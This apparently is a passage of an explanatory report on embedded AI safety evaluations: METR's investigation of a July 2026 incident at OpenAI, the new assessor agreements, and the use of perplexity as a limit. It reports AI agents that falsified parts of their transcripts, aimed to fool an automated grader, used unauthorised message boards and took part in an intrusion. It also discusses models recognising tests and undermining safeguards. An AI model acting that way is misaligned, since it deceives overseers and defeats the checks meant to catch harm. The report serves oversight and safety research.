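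On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simpler search for agents that had communicated with each other. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

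The new data led METR to expand and revise its report significantly, so the report's conclusions depended partly on what OpenAI supplied. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them and used about $400,000 of free API credits. They warn that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale, but they could have missed subtler cases.

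The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The precaution was sensible, but it limited the investigators to studying what the model had already done.

For example, the agents seemed to assume that the automated grader would not read their reasoning. METR suggests they might have learned this in training or inferred it from a paper about the test. With access to the model, the investigators could have removed the paper and checked whether the agents still assumed this.

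Activations might also have helped show whether agents that considered altering their transcripts meant to fool humans. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the grader and did not mention fooling humans. But written reasoning can be incomplete, as Anthropic found when its natural language autoencoders detected awareness of testing that Claude had not expressed. In principle, OpenAI could run the saved transcripts back through the model and record the activations without letting the model act again, although this would be expensive for transcripts of this length.

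OpenAI and METR had also agreed to leave some questions out of the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

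### The September pledges

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for limits on the pace of AI development and presented embedded evaluators as a first step, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

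Ten days later, OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors make them public.

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment described how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, and it increased concern that AI might soon build more powerful AI on its own.

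### The agreements of 16 November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (the interpretability company that made Ember) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab). The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of METR's two earlier arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Length | Who sets the questions | What it may publish |
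|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, information about AI use and monitoring | Three weeks for the red-teamer on site | METR led the study | A public report, with non-public details only if Anthropic approved them |
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts with raw reasoning, and the agents' messages | Six days | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI | A public report, after OpenAI's redactions |
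| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | Four months | Apollo tests four agreed claims | Two public reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Not stated in OpenAI's description | Work focuses on monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Checkpoints to sample from, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | One training run in the first phase | METR, within that run | Reports under OpenAI's publication and disclosure rules |
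| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Agreed topic, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more access | A public report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date with access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. It could give several checkpoints the same prompt to find out when a bad behaviour first appeared. Customers can't do this because they get only finished models. But sampling produces text, so this access alone doesn't let METR study the model's activations.

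Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for attempts by models to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Training data could be especially useful for the first question, since a finished model doesn't show which examples influenced it.

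### The only agreement that names model internals

Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. For instance, they could use a closed model to test the kind of probe that Goodfire built to detect reward hacking. Of the four agreements, this is the closest to the interpretability access that researchers have proposed for closed models.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may also have commercial interests involving both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI considered buying it.

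Goodfire's work remains just as useful for fixing a model, because OpenAI's researchers can act on a finding during training, whereas a public report might come too late. But the public will have less reason to rely on Goodfire's conclusions than on those of an assessor whose main job is to report to outsiders.

### Rules on publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI pays for the computation but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals significantly affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly.

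Transluce has more independence than OpenAI's 2025 contracts allowed, which required written approval before publication. It will disclose what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report without redactions.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

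Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

### Whether the agreements meet the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other about a problem.

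Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage an employee who wants to raise a concern that managers have ignored.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety employees, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing by OpenAI has made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, but embedded assessors depend on employees' willingness to help them.

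OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

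OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect raw reasoning and training methods, since competitors could use both. That reason is weaker for restricting interviews, because OpenAI can already remove secrets from the published reports. The agreements give outsiders valuable access that OpenAI didn't have to offer, but not as much as employees have, as Transluce says of its own access.

### Recommendations for embedded assessments

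*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out seven design questions. They cover an assessment's scope, timing and duration, how assessors gather information, the terms of their engagement, what they disclose, and how they escalate concerns. The paper recommends that companies start immediately with three subjects: the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

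GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A continuous assessor could follow a model from early training to internal use, and would already be there when something went wrong. Transluce's six-week pilot is far from continuous, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. The pilot has a clear escalation procedure, which GovAI also recommends.

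In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that outside evaluators should have access throughout a model's development. They have often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo objects to this because a model could cause harm inside the company long before then, safety also depends on the company's procedures, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

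The July incident supports the first of these arguments. The main model was internal, so tests of a finished public model would not have covered it. METR also notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An assessor with training transcripts might have noticed this, though OpenAI's own staff had the same data and did not prevent the attack.

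Apollo Research has argued elsewhere that evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's description of Apollo's pilot lists models, checkpoints and training data, but not activations. Apollo can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but if the model behaves well in both, it will be harder to tell without activations whether it noticed the tests.

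### Publishing perplexity in place of access

On 22 November, OpenAI also released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which contains previously internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

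The measurements are log-perplexities, or average negative log-probabilities per token, for base models. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to a perplexity of about 2.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason, which this statistic does not measure. The scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and improved again with an unreleased model. OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, and its change of tokenizer (the program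 that divides text into tokens) may have affected the scores.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that per-token scores are not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict.

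Suppose two models give the same 1,000-word text the same total log-probability, −1,000, but one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-probability | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Negative log-probability per word | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model B would pass a limit of 0.68 per token and model A would not, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens would remove this problem. The companies would also need to use the same test text and make sure none of their models had trained on it.

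Customers can't measure the perplexity of OpenAI's current models, as they could with GPT-3, so they have to trust the company's figures. They also can't break an average down by subject to see where a model has improved.

The release is still useful because it gives outsiders information about an unreleased model and reveals almost nothing that would help someone copy it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the July incident, welcomed the release and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. An embedded assessor with the base model and the test text could check OpenAI's figures without revealing either.

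### On-site access compared with an API

An API that ran approved experiments on a company's servers would give researchers a different kind of access from an embedded assessment.

| | Embedded assessment | API for experiments on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Training data, internal records and staff, with activations in only one of OpenAI's four agreements | Activations, but little information about the company |
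| Security | The company screens visitors and supplies their computers | The company must limit what many remote users can extract |
| Researchers served | A few people at a time | Potentially hundreds or more |
| Reproducibility | Outsiders can't repeat the work | Other users can repeat it while the model is available |

Embedded assessors can learn much more than API users about how a company handles risk. METR couldn't have gotten its interviews, or the records it used to trace messages between agents, through an API. But being on site doesn't necessarily tell assessors more about a model's computation. A researcher who could run approved probes through an API might learn more about a model's activations than most current embedded assessors do.

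Companies can more easily show on-site evaluators material that they wouldn't send over the internet. OpenAI, for example, lets Transluce read the raw reasoning that it hides from customers. The main remaining risk is that visitors will remember what they see. Sharing the same material through an API would also require the download limits described earlier.

Three people investigated the July incident and six will work on Apollo's pilot, while the European eDIF pilot served 16 researchers with one university server. More researchers would test more hypotheses, including some that neither the company nor its assessors had considered. Companies also choose their assessors. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

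The biggest weakness of on-site work is that it is hard to reproduce. By their third visit, METR's investigators had the fuller set of transcripts, but they could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on it. Outsiders can't repeat any of them without the same data. An API would let a second team rerun an experiment or change one detail, if the company kept the model available and recorded any changes to it. On-site assessors could make such an API more trustworthy by checking that its results came from the model customers use.
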